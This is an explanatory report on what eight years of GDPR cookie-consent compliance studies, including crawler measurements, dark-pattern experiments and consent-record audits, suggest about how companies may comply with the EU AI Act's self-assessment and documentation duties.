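# What the first years of GDPR compliance predict about AI regulation in practice

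## What do the GDPR and the AI Act ask of companies, and why compare them?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on the use of personal data. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Both laws rely heavily on companies to check themselves. A company works out the risks of what it plans to do, writes down its reasoning and keeps the record in case a regulator asks for it. If the company breaks the rules, the regulator can fine it a share of its worldwide turnover.

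Researchers have had more than eight years to measure how companies responded to the GDPR. They cannot yet do the same for the largest part of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems, because those rules do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the GDPR record is the closest evidence of how such duties work in practice. How well it applies to the AI Act depends on what each law requires and what compliance studies measure.

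### The GDPR

The European Union's GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. It binds "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use the data, and "processors", which handle data on a controller's behalf. A company with an establishment in the EU must comply wherever its servers are. So must a company with no EU presence if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Having a website that Europeans can open does not by itself bring a company under the law.

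Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. ISW Legal's *The Regulation*, an annotated copy of the law, lists six and stresses that consent is only one of them. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the company's "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests override them. If a company relies on consent, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a clear affirmative act. According to ISW Legal's *Article 7 Conditions for consent*, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the company must be able to show that the person consented.

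That last requirement is part of a wider principle that the GDPR calls accountability, which requires a company to follow the rules and be able to show that it does. Most GDPR paperwork comes from this principle. Companies keep records of what they do with data, write impact assessments before risky projects and, in some cases, appoint a data protection officer to advise on compliance and monitor it internally.

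National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country where the company has its main EU base takes the lead. This rule, known as the one-stop-shop, put many of the largest technology companies under Ireland's regulator. The maximum fine for breaching the core principles, the consent rules or people's rights is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to keep records, assess impacts or appoint a data protection officer is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher.

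### Why cookie banners belong to a different law

The duty to ask for cookie consent comes from a law older than the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, although consent banners are probably the GDPR's best-known effect. Since 2009, Article 5(3) of the directive has required consent before a website stores or reads information on a visitor's device. Eduverse's *Security, confidentiality and the cookie rule* describes the article as the legal basis of every consent banner and notes that it also covers device identifiers. Cookies that a site strictly needs for something the visitor asked for, such as a shopping basket, are exempt.

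The directive does not define consent. It used the definition in the EU's 1995 data protection law until the GDPR replaced that law, and it now uses the GDPR's. *Planet49*, a German case about an online lottery with a pre-ticked box for advertising cookies, tested how the directive and the GDPR fit together. An Advocate General, a legal adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, argued that consent has to meet the same requirements for cookies as for personal data in general. The Court agreed in *Planet49* (2019), ruling that a pre-ticked box is not consent, whether or not the cookie holds personal data.

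The ePrivacy Directive borrows the GDPR's definition of consent but not its penalties. A directive works through national laws, so each country chooses its own enforcer and penalties, and Eduverse's *ePrivacy Directive (Directive 2002/58/EC)* lists no EU-level fines. In Spain, a cookie violation is a slight offence with a maximum fine of €30,000. ConsentStack's *ePrivacy Directive*, a vendor's guide to the national rules, also mentions this category of offence. The GDPR's 4% ceiling applies to what a company does with personal data after collecting it. A study that finds a faulty cookie banner has therefore usually found a breach of national ePrivacy law, judged by the GDPR's definition of consent.

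The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in November 2025. The AI Act changes have become law, but the GDPR changes were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared.

### The AI Act

The AI Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is for. They apply to "providers", which develop an AI system or model and place it on the market, and to "deployers", which use a system in their work. According to the European Commission, the vast majority of AI systems now in use, such as spam filters, are in a minimal-risk group for which the Act adds no rules.

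At the other end, the AI Act prohibits nine practices. Eight, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, have been illegal since February 2025. The ninth concerns systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to providers who build a system for that purpose and to those whose system foreseeably produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards.

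High-risk systems are either stand-alone or embedded in products. Stand-alone systems are used for purposes the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Product-embedded systems are safety components in goods that EU product law already regulates, such as lifts and toys. Before selling either kind, the provider must set up risk management, check the quality of its data, build in logging and human oversight, make the system adequately accurate and secure, and write technical documentation that lets an authority verify all of this.

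For most stand-alone systems, no outsider reviews that work before sale. Independent assessors have a role only for biometric systems, so a provider of hiring software, for example, certifies itself. A provider can also avoid the high-risk duties if it concludes that its system, though on the list, poses no significant risk. It must then document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states refused and only simplified the form, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

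Transparency duties are lighter. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, put a visible label on deepfakes, and add a machine-readable mark to AI-generated content.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. All providers of these models must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

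| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Main enforcer | Maximum fine (the higher figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025; the ninth from 2 December 2026 | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| High-risk, stand-alone | 2 December 2027 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk, in products | 2 August 2028 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
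| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | Duties 2 August 2025; Commission powers 2 August 2026 | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €700 million for a prohibited practice and €300 million for other violations, compared with €400 million under the GDPR. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act sets the maximum at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, instead of the higher.

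The "national authorities" include bodies that already police toys or medical devices, which become AI regulators when those products contain AI. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reaches its total by counting these bodies. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but the version of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* online in April 2026 listed a contact point for only eight of the 27, three of them provisional.

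The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole charge of general-purpose models, whose providers face the fines set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*. The office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National supervisors keep some sensitive areas, such as policing and banking, even when the provider built the model. For the systems it supervises, the office can enter premises, accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) likens these powers to those of competition regulators. Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission's power to fine model providers began a year after their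 duties did.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The table's dates for high-risk systems are new. The rules were originally due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026 and to systems embedded in products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed these dates by sixteen and twelve months respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to its preamble, the dates were postponed because neither the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply nor the national authorities were ready on time.

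Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system on sale before 2 December 2027 comes under the AI Act's high-risk rules only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside those rules for years if its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The GDPR made no such exception for existing uses of data, which companies had two years to bring into line. The change in companies' behaviour in December 2027 may therefore be less visible than in May 2018, when they sent out a wave of new privacy notices.

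The AI Omnibus also softened a duty that has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support it, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee a specific level in any individual. A company that runs a sensible training course has probably complied, regardless of how much its employees learned.

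### Which duties match

Several AI Act duties have a recognisable relative in the GDPR.

| GDPR duty | Closest AI Act duty | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment before risky uses of data | Fundamental rights impact assessment by some deployers; risk management by providers | Risk management continues for the life of the system |
| Records and proof of compliance | Technical documentation and logs | The provider must finish the documentation before sale |
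| Privacy notice | Chatbot disclosure and deepfake labels | The AI Act notices are much shorter |
| Data protection officer | No single post; trained human overseers and a quality management system | The officer has legal protection against dismissal for doing the job |
| Data security and breach notification | Cybersecurity and serious-incident reports | 72 hours for a data breach, generally up to 15 days for an AI incident |
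| Valid consent | None for most systems | The AI Act seldom gives the affected person a choice |

The AI Act explicitly links its impact assessments to those under the GDPR. A deployer that has already written a GDPR assessment may refer to it, or copy the relevant parts, in the assessment that the AI Act requires. This saves effort, but it may also repeat any weaknesses in the GDPR document.

The GDPR and the AI Act are only partly alike. The GDPR protects a fundamental right and applies to personal data wherever it goes, while the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are closer to product safety law, with most of the work due before the product reaches a customer. Supervision of general-purpose models has no precedent in the GDPR, because one central body has been in charge of it from the start. The comparison is strongest for duties to assess, document and inform, which make up a large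 share of the AI Act's requirements.

### Paperwork, conduct and result

Claims that the GDPR "worked" or "failed" often rest on different measurements. A researcher can measure paperwork (whether the required document, notice or staff position exists), conduct (whether the company acted differently because of the law) or results (whether the harm the law targets fell).

A consent banner shows how far paperwork and practice can diverge. Suppose a news website buys a ready-made banner from a company known as a consent management platform. The banner appears on the first visit, lists the site's advertising partners and offers a button to refuse. The platform logs every click, so the site has evidence to show a regulator and passes on paperwork.

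Now a researcher opens the site in a fresh browser and records the traffic. The site sets advertising cookies before the researcher clicks anything, and pressing "refuse" doesn't remove them. The site is doing what it did before it had a banner, so it fails on conduct. It also fails on the result, because the same advertising companies receive the same identifier and can still recognise the visitor on the next site. In April 2025, according to ConsentStack, the Dutch data protection authority warned 50 organisations over misleading banners or tracking cookies placed without consent.

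Box-ticking is compliance that produces the documents, notices or job roles without changing what the organisation does. Substantive compliance changes what the organisation does in the way the law intended. Box-ticking can happen in good faith. For example, the owner of a small website may install a cookie banner, assume that it blocks cookies, and never check.

Even substantive compliance does not guarantee a better result. A site might remove its cookies while its advertising partners start identifying visitors by their device settings. Tracking can also fall without any website changing anything, for example if a browser maker blocks tracking cookies by default. In a simple before-and-after study, that fall would look like an effect of the law. Evidence about results therefore needs a comparison group, which makes it scarcer than evidence about paperwork.

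The same distinctions apply to a CV-screening system. The paperwork is the technical file. Conduct would be the provider testing the system, finding that it marks down women, and retraining or withdrawing it. The result would be fewer qualified women being turned down for interviews. Only the provider and the employer can watch the system at work, whereas anyone with a browser can watch a website set a cookie. The authorities can demand the system's data sets and source code, but independent researchers, who produced much of what is known about GDPR compliance, have no general right to either.

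## How many websites obeyed the consent rules?

Most popular European websites did not obey the consent rules, according to every large independent study since 2018. Far more consent banners now let visitors refuse tracking than in the GDPR's first year, but few meet even a short list of legal conditions. The figures vary widely, mainly because researchers applied different tests to different sites.

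### How a compliance crawl works

To measure compliance, researchers use a crawler, a program that opens websites in an automated browser and records what appears. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues ran theirs in August and September 2024 and describe it in detail in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (2025).

The sample included the 10,000 most popular sites with the national domain ending, such as .dk for Denmark, in each of 31 European countries, or fewer where a country did not have that many. This suits a comparison between countries because regulators are national. But it leaves out all .com sites, even those popular in Denmark, so it does not match what Danes see online.

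To find the banner, the crawler then loaded each page, waited ten seconds and moved the mouse, because some sites show no banner until they detect a visitor. It searched for a box that stays in place over the page's content, and checked it for any of 363 phrases typical of consent banners.

The crawler classified buttons by comparing their text with 4,081 labels that the researchers had sorted by hand into accept, reject, settings, save and pay. Some labels required judgement. The researchers counted "accept necessary cookies" as a way to reject, for example, and "close" as a way to accept. They also gave each button a visibility score based on features such as its size, colour and contrast. They treated two buttons as equally prominent if their scores differed by less than 0.5, a threshold they chose after inspecting buttons on either side of it.

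Last came the legal test. The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given", which a program cannot judge directly, so the researchers replaced it with conditions that a program can check. A banner passed if it met all three:

- The first screen has both an accept and a reject option, and they are about equally prominent.
- No optional purpose, such as personalised advertising, is ticked in advance.
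- The visitor can agree to some purposes and not others, through checkboxes on the first screen or a settings option.

A banner that passes the test may still be illegal, because the test does not check whether the site sets cookies before the visitor clicks, whether the explanation is adequate or how hard it is to withdraw consent later. The pass rate is therefore an upper limit on the compliance rate. The legality of some designs is also uncertain. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) rates a banner whose only reject button is in the upper corner as "likely compliant", because its authors knew of no specific guidance on that design.

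A crawler also makes mistakes, so researchers compare its results with what people see. Precision is the share of the crawler's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. The F1 score combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, and a perfect score is 1. On 3,100 screenshots checked by hand, the crawler used by Nouwens and colleagues had an F1 score of 0.99 for finding both banners and reject options, but only 0.67 for detecting whether boxes were pre-ticked. Their figures on reject options are therefore much more reliable than those on pre-ticked boxes.

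### The first two years

Many websites added consent banners around the time the GDPR took effect. Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, inspected the 500 most popular sites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU. In January 2018, 46.1% of the sites had a consent banner. By the end of May, days after the law began to apply, 62.1% had one. In Italy the share rose from 21.3% to 66.7%. The EU average then barely grew, reaching 63.2% in October.

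Many of the new banners only announced that the site used cookies, or offered a single "OK" button. Degeling's team found only 37 sites that asked for explicit consent before setting cookies. They also found an online marketing website that used an elaborate consent tool but had declared all its cookies "necessary", so the tool displayed a notice with no choices.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, a 2020 paper by Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, tested whether consent banners met three legal conditions. Visitors had to consent by a clear action, rejecting everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. The researchers used a crawler that could read banners from five leading consent management platforms, and in September 2019 it found 680 of them on the 10,000 most popular sites in the UK.

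Only 80 sites, or 11.8%, passed. Half of all the sites had no "reject all" button anywhere, and 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting. Pre-ticked boxes, which do not count as consent, appeared on 56.2% of sites. A third treated actions such as scrolling down the page or merely visiting it as agreement. Of the 80 sites that passed, 73 used the same platform, Quantcast.

### Larger samples and older pages

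A crawler built around five products reveals little about sites that use other products or custom banners. To cover those sites, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) trained language models to read banners of any design in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*. They started from 97,090 sites popular in 15 countries in March 2023 and successfully crawled 85,443 of them, in eleven languages.

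Their crawler opened the settings pages as well as the first screen, then visited the site afresh for each available choice and recorded the cookies that followed. Another model separated cookies for analytics and advertising, which need consent, from the rest. To avoid false accusations, the researchers counted a site as tracking only if they found at least two such cookies.

The crawler found at least one potential violation on 72.2% of the sites. Of the sites with a banner, 73.4% set tracking cookies before the visitor had made any choice. Of the banners with an accept button, 56.7% had no reject button, and many sites with a reject button kept tracking people who used it. Almost a third of the sites that tracked visitors appeared to show no banner, though the share falls to about a quarter after allowing for the crawler's errors.

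The 72.2% figure makes compliance look better than it was, because every violation on the list involves tracking cookies and the crawler found those on only 64,828 sites. Among those sites, the share with a potential violation works out to about 95%.

Popular sites were more likely to have a consent banner, but they were no better at waiting for consent. Among tracking sites in a country's top 1,000, 24.4% had no banner, compared with 55.8% in the least popular group that Bouhoula and colleagues sampled. Yet 75.7% of the top sites with a banner set tracking cookies before the visitor made a choice, compared with 68.2% in the least popular group. Larger companies seem to have put more care into what a visitor or regulator would see first.

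The 2024 crawl by Nouwens and colleagues, the largest of these studies, gathered data from 254,148 sites and found banners on 67% of them. On the first screen, 88% of banners had an accept option and 45% had a reject option. Only 15% of banners met all three conditions, and the most common reason for failure was a missing reject option. 30% of banners offered no choice between purposes, and 24% made the reject option harder to see than the accept option. Pre-ticked boxes, which were common in the 2019 sample, caused 3% to fail.

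None of these crawls can show how the same banners changed over several years. To study that, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used web archives in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*. They replayed saved copies of pages from 11,364 sites in 30 countries, taken from 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. Where one archive had lost part of a page, they tried to fill the gap from another. One of the researchers works for CNIL, the French data protection authority.

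Banners appeared on 21.8% of the sites in 2018 and on 35.7% in 2024. Of the 2,479 sites where a banner was detected throughout the period, 73 (2.94%) offered both an accept and a reject option in 2018, and 760 (30.66%) did in 2024. The largest increases came during 2022 and between December 2023 and September 2024.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | Sites | Period | What the figure counts | Result |
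|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degeling and colleagues | 6,357 in 28 countries | May 2018 | Sites with any banner | 62.1% |
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2020 | 680 in the UK, using five platforms | September 2019 | Sites passing three conditions | 11.8% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues | 85,443 | Site list from March 2023 | Sites with a potential violation | 72.2% |
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2025 | 254,148 in 31 countries | August–September 2024 | Banners passing three conditions | 15% |
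| Dimova and colleagues | 2,479 that always had a banner | September 2024 | Banners with accept and reject options | 30.66% |

The 11.8% covers British sites with one of five products, while the 15% covers all kinds of banners across Europe, so the difference between them doesn't show slow progress. The conditions also changed. A faint grey reject link next to a bright accept button could pass in 2020, as long as both took one click, but would fail in 2025.

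How researchers test a condition can matter more than how many conditions they set. In 2020, Nouwens and colleagues examined the banners and found implied consent on 32.5% of sites. Bouhoula and colleagues went back to sites using the same five platforms, recorded the cookies instead, and found tracking before any choice on 72.2% of those sites. They attributed part of the gap to the earlier study's smaller sample, but the rest probably comes from sites that had already started tracking when their banners asked for permission.

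Studies also differ in where a reject option must appear to count. The 2025 test counts only those on the first screen, because accepting and rejecting must be equally easy and few people go further. In the 2020 study's experiment, participants opened a second page 6.9% of the time. When Dimova and colleagues compare countries, they count a reject button on any screen. That should make their figures higher, but they found reject options on a smaller share of banners in 2024 than the 45% in the 2025 study.

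Part of the reason may be that their crawler missed many banners. When they inspected 500 sites by hand, it had detected only 53.2% of the banners they found. Archived pages often lack the pieces needed to load a banner, and the archive's computers visited from the United States, where some sites show fewer banners. In a separate comparison on 500 sites, the crawler detected 73.7% of the banners from an EU connection and 65.0% from an American one.

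The true share of banners with a reject option in 2024 was probably higher than 30.66%, because the archive probably missed banners with that option more often than banners without it. The archive sometimes fails to capture the chain of requests that loads a platform's banner, and the two largest platforms' banners had reject options more often than banners that websites built themselves.

There is stronger evidence that reject options became more common than there is for exactly how common they are. In the 2025 study's review of earlier research, most studies from 2020 found reject options on less than 10% of banners, while more recent ones found them on 22% to 61%. Dimova and colleagues used a different method, replaying the same sites' old pages, and found a similar rise.

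The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, also checked whether the country's 1,000 most visited sites set advertising cookies before users made a choice, whether rejecting was as easy as accepting, and whether the sites set such cookies without consent. ICO (2025) reported that 415 sites passed without intervention, and that 979 had passed by their latest test, after the regulator contacted the others. The other 2025 study found that only 21% of British banners passed, but it included sites far down the popularity ranking and also required banners to let users choose between purposes.

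The older tests also miss newer designs. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) checked 14,000 sites from EU, US and worldwide rankings for 19 manipulative patterns. Nine of the patterns, such as charging a fee to refuse, were new to automated testing. The study found that sites frequently obstruct people who try to withdraw consent, which a test of the first screen cannot detect.

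### Denmark and the part of a rule that is easy to check

The figures differ widely between countries, even though the same definition of consent applies everywhere. The first three columns below come from the 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues, and the last from Dimova and colleagues. All the figures are for 2024.

| Country | Sites with a banner | Banners with a reject option (first screen) | Banners passing all three conditions | Banners with a reject option (any screen, archived pages) |
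|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 77% | 58% | 28% | 43% |
| Slovakia | 77% | 55% | 25% | 43% |
| France | 73% | 63% | 23% | 42% |
| Germany | 78% | 54% | 19% | 38% |
| Denmark | 75% | 72% | 17% | 61% |
| Poland | 71% | 29% | 10% | 20% |
| Netherlands | 71% | 43% | 9% | 26% |
| Bulgaria | 61% | 20% | 4% | 14% |
| Slovenia | 72% | 20% | 3% | 18% |

The archive figures come from small samples. Denmark's 61%, for example, is 40 of 66 sites. Still, the two studies rank countries in largely the same order, with Denmark first for reject options and Bulgaria and Slovenia near the bottom. Enforcement may explain some of the differences between countries.

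Denmark also shows how misleading a single indicator can be. Of the 7,149 Danish banners in the 2025 study, 5,119 had a reject option on the first screen, the highest share of any country, but only 1,210 met all three conditions. More than three-quarters of the Danish banners with a reject option therefore failed another condition, compared with about half in Spain. Denmark ranks well ahead of Spain on reject options alone, but well behind it on all three conditions together.

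Danish banners seem to have fallen short in two ways. Their median visibility score was 2.05 for accept options and 1.25 for reject options, a difference well above the 0.5 that the researchers allowed. In Spain the difference was 0.42. Also, only 24% of Danish banners had a settings option, compared with 54% across all countries. About half had checkboxes on the first screen instead, so at least 23% had neither. Pre-ticked boxes explain little of the shortfall, because only 311 Danish banners had them.

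Many Danish sites may have failed in the same way because they started from the same suppliers' templates. Two companies, Usercentrics and Cookie Information, provided nearly half of all Danish banners. Across Europe, only 17% of Usercentrics banners and 10% of Cookie Information banners passed the test.

Companies probably comply first with the parts of a rule that are easy to check. Anyone can see at a glance whether a banner has a reject button, but deciding whether the button is prominent enough requires measuring it and judging how prominent it should be. Similarly, under the AI Act, checking that a deepfake has a label will be easy, but checking that people notice and understand the label will take more work. Counting labels could therefore overstate compliance, as counting reject buttons does in Denmark.

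### The companies that supply the banners

Consent management platforms grew from a niche product into the usual source of banners. Dimova and colleagues found them on 11.6% of sites in 2018 and 40.29% in 2024. In a 2025 study using a longer list of products, Nouwens and colleagues found them on 44.5% of sites and traced two-thirds of all banners to them. Three of the 115 platforms they counted, Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust, provided 37% of the platform banners.

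The market shares of consent management platforms also depend on the sample. According to *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024), OneTrust led the world market in December 2023 with 27.6%, but had only 7.4% among European sites that existed throughout the paper's nine years of data.

Free tools lost market share to commercial services. In the archive study, 53.19% of websites that used a consent platform in 2018 relied on Cookies Consent, an open-source script that any website can copy, but only 5.94% did by 2024. Over the same period, OneTrust grew from 11 sites to 917, and Cookiebot, now part of Usercentrics, grew from 136 to 1,090. Many of these services supply a banner, scan the customer's site for cookies and charge a monthly fee, so websites were evidently willing to pay for help with compliance.

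Results varied widely among the platforms that websites paid for. In the 2025 study, 65% of banners from Shopify, which sells software for online shops, met all three conditions. The pass rate was 41% for OneTrust, 8% for CookieYes and 4% for Osano. The best-performing platforms also supplied few of the banners. Shopify supplied about 1% of the platform banners, while CookieYes and Usercentrics, which had a pass rate of 17%, together supplied nearly 30%.

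The archive study found higher compliance for some of the same companies because it checked only for a reject option. By that standard, 55.16% of Cookiebot banners complied in 2024, as did 49.19% of OneTrust's and 13.39% of those from Cookies Consent. Among websites without a consent platform, 26.69% complied. A website could therefore buy a market leader's product, have a reject button, and still fail a fuller test.

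The two research teams disagree about how much responsibility the platforms bear. Nouwens and colleagues calculated that the choice of platform explains 17.8% of the variation in compliance, far more than a site's popularity (0.1%) or the existence of national guidance (0.8%). They conclude that regulators should target the platforms. But their figure is probably too high. Their statistics imply a sample size of 270,369, which is their full list of target sites, including about 100,000 that had no detected banner or could not be reached. A site with no banner has no platform and cannot pass, so some of the apparent effect of choosing a platform may be the effect of having a banner.

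Dimova and colleagues argue that website owners drove most of the improvement. Reject options became more common at about the same pace on sites with and without a consent platform, and no major platform ever moved all its customers to a compliant design. This is good evidence that the platforms did not lead the change, but they may still have some influence, because owners who never touch the settings keep the platform's default design. Shopify's record suggests that a good default can help, although a third of its customers' banners failed too.

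Recent British experience supports the case for working through suppliers. The platforms that supply consent banners serve nearly 80% of the UK's 500 most visited sites, according to the ICO. After discussions with the regulator, the platforms made significant changes so that their banners comply by default.

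## How did banner design steer people, and were their choices respected?

Visitors see a consent banner while trying to do something else, so small details of its design can decide what they agree to. Details that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make are called dark patterns. Leaving the reject button off the first screen, one of the most common dark patterns, raised consent by 13 to 30 percentage points in most studies that measured it. People who refused received far fewer advertising cookies on average, but many sites still set some, and a few recorded the refusal as consent.

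### A missing reject button

If the first screen has no reject button, a visitor who wants to refuse must open the settings, find the right control and save the result. Nouwens and colleagues tested how this affects people in an experiment that accompanied their 2019 crawl of British sites. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed a consent pop-up on every fourth page they visited during their normal browsing. Each person answered eight pop-up designs four times each.

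Removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 percentage points for pop-ups that blocked the page and 23 for banners that did not. The sample was small, so the 22-point figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 29. Blocking the page made no difference to how often people consented, although they ignored non-blocking banners far more often.

Most of the participants were young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list, so they probably understood consent screens better than most people do. Yet when the researchers showed them a record of their own answers, 25 of the 40 said it did not fully match what they wanted, and they most often gave the interface as the reason. Some felt that a pop-up had forced them to accept, even though they could have refused on its second page.

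Later studies with larger samples found that hiding the decline option on a second screen raised consent. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024), conducted with the French regulator CNIL, found an increase of 13 points among 3,947 people in France, who looked up product details on three fictitious shopping sites, each with a banner. *Okay whatever* (Habib, Li and colleagues, 2022) found an increase of 30 points in an experiment in which 1,109 people used a prototype shop with one of 12 banner designs. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, which draws on a consent platform's records of real visitors, found an increase of 19 points.

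These figures differ partly because a missing button can only sway people who would otherwise have refused. In the 40-person experiment, 45% refused when the button was on the first screen and 23% when it was not, so about half of the refusers gave up. On the live platform, about 20% of visitors pressed "reject all" when they could, so 19 points was nearly the largest effect possible. An experiment with 228 British users found no significant difference. But *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy rules, ranks the missing button as the design choice that most affects consent.

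### Prominence, ticked boxes and wording

A bright accept button beside a pale reject button still lets the visitor refuse with one click, so its effect is smaller and harder to measure. In a German experiment that Bielova's team reviewed, 79% of people accepted when the accept button stood out and 72% when the two buttons looked alike. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) found no significant effect.

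That null result is weak evidence, because a small study can easily miss a difference of seven points. Bielova and colleagues calculated that even with 4,000 people divided among six banners, they could reliably detect only differences of more than 6.4 points. Their study found that highlighting the decline button substantially changed people's choices. Two other designs worked even better. One used traffic-light colours, and the other spelled out the consequences on buttons such as "Continue without being tracked".

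Participants saw their assigned design on the first two sites and a neutral banner on the third, and the earlier design still influenced their choices there. People seem to carry habits from one site to the next, so a site with a fair banner may collect consent given out of habits learned on other sites.

*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* found that 38% of otherwise compliant banners made the accept button more prominent. It measured prominence with a computer-vision model that estimates which parts of an image attract the eye. Checking only for a highlighted button would have caught 27%, because size, position and replacing a button with a plain link also affect prominence. EU sites were about 48% more likely than sites elsewhere to use such tactics, perhaps because they had more to gain from subtle nudges once obvious ones became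 illegal.

Pre-ticked boxes work differently, by treating inaction as agreement. A visitor who presses "save" without reading accepts everything on the list. Nouwens and colleagues cite research in which pre-ticking the options raised acceptance from 0.16% to 83.55%, by far the largest effect of any pattern here. The Court of Justice ruled against pre-ticked boxes in unusually clear terms, and by 2024 they had become rare. The law seems to have removed the most powerful dark pattern from most banners.

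Confusing labels matter less than one might expect. Habib and colleagues found no significant difference when buttons said "accept all" and "necessary only" instead of the less specific "accept" and "decline". Wording mattered mainly when it framed the choice as a gain or a loss. Visitors are more confused about the consequences of their choice. In one survey, 48% thought declining would block or break the website.

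Regulators disagree about what some buttons mean. The French authority treats closing a banner with an "X" as a refusal and the Swedish one does not, according to the 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues, so the same click may count as a different legal choice in each country.

Reading more would seldom help people choose. In the 2019 British sample, half of the sites that named their advertising partners listed more than 315, and the descriptions took an average of 32 minutes to read. In the 40-person experiment, participants consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 responses.

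What people say they do with banners differs from what they do. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a German survey in which 33% of internet users said they customise their choices, and a study of actual behaviour in which 0.4% of visitors opened the detailed settings and 68% ignored or closed the banner. Surveys of how people use banners are evidently a poor guide to whether the choice works.

### What websites recorded

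To see whether a site respects a refusal, researchers have to look at what it stores and sends after the visitor clicks. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, examined the consent record. In April 2018 IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, published a common format for these records. When a visitor answers a banner, the consent platform saves a coded string in the browser, listing the purposes and advertisers the visitor has accepted. Advertisers on the page can read the string to learn what they may do.

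The researchers crawled 28,257 European sites and found 1,426 whose banners used this format. On 141 of them, about 10%, the string recorded consent before the visitor had clicked anything, which IAB Europe's own rules forbid.

They then tested refusals on 560 sites in languages they could read. On 27 sites, about 5%, the string recorded consent to everything after an explicit refusal. Another 38 offered no way to refuse. The most common problem was pre-selected options, which steered people towards consent on 236 sites.

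A false consent record can also spread to other websites. Some platforms stored the consent string in a shared cookie that platforms on other sites could read, and 20 sites recorded consent in that cookie after the visitor had refused. Another site could then treat the visitor as having agreed, without doing anything wrong itself.

### What refusal changed

Recording a user's choice accurately does not guarantee that tracking stops, so other researchers have counted cookies. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) found an average of 12.8 cookies per site after refusal and 50.6 after acceptance. Some of the 12.8 were legitimate, such as those a site needs to function. Marketing cookies made up 13% of cookies after refusal and 34% after acceptance, or fewer than two per site compared with about 17. Refusing therefore made a large difference, though the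 true number of marketing cookies may be higher because the researchers could not classify about half of all cookies.

Most such tests start with an empty browser. Real visitors arrive with cookies from sites where they clicked "accept", and *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (Rasaii, Dao and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to those cookies. When someone accepts tracking on a recipe site, for example, an advertising company may store an identifier in their browser. If they later open a news site that uses the same company, the browser automatically sends that identifier back to the company as the page loads, before they have touched the news site's banner.

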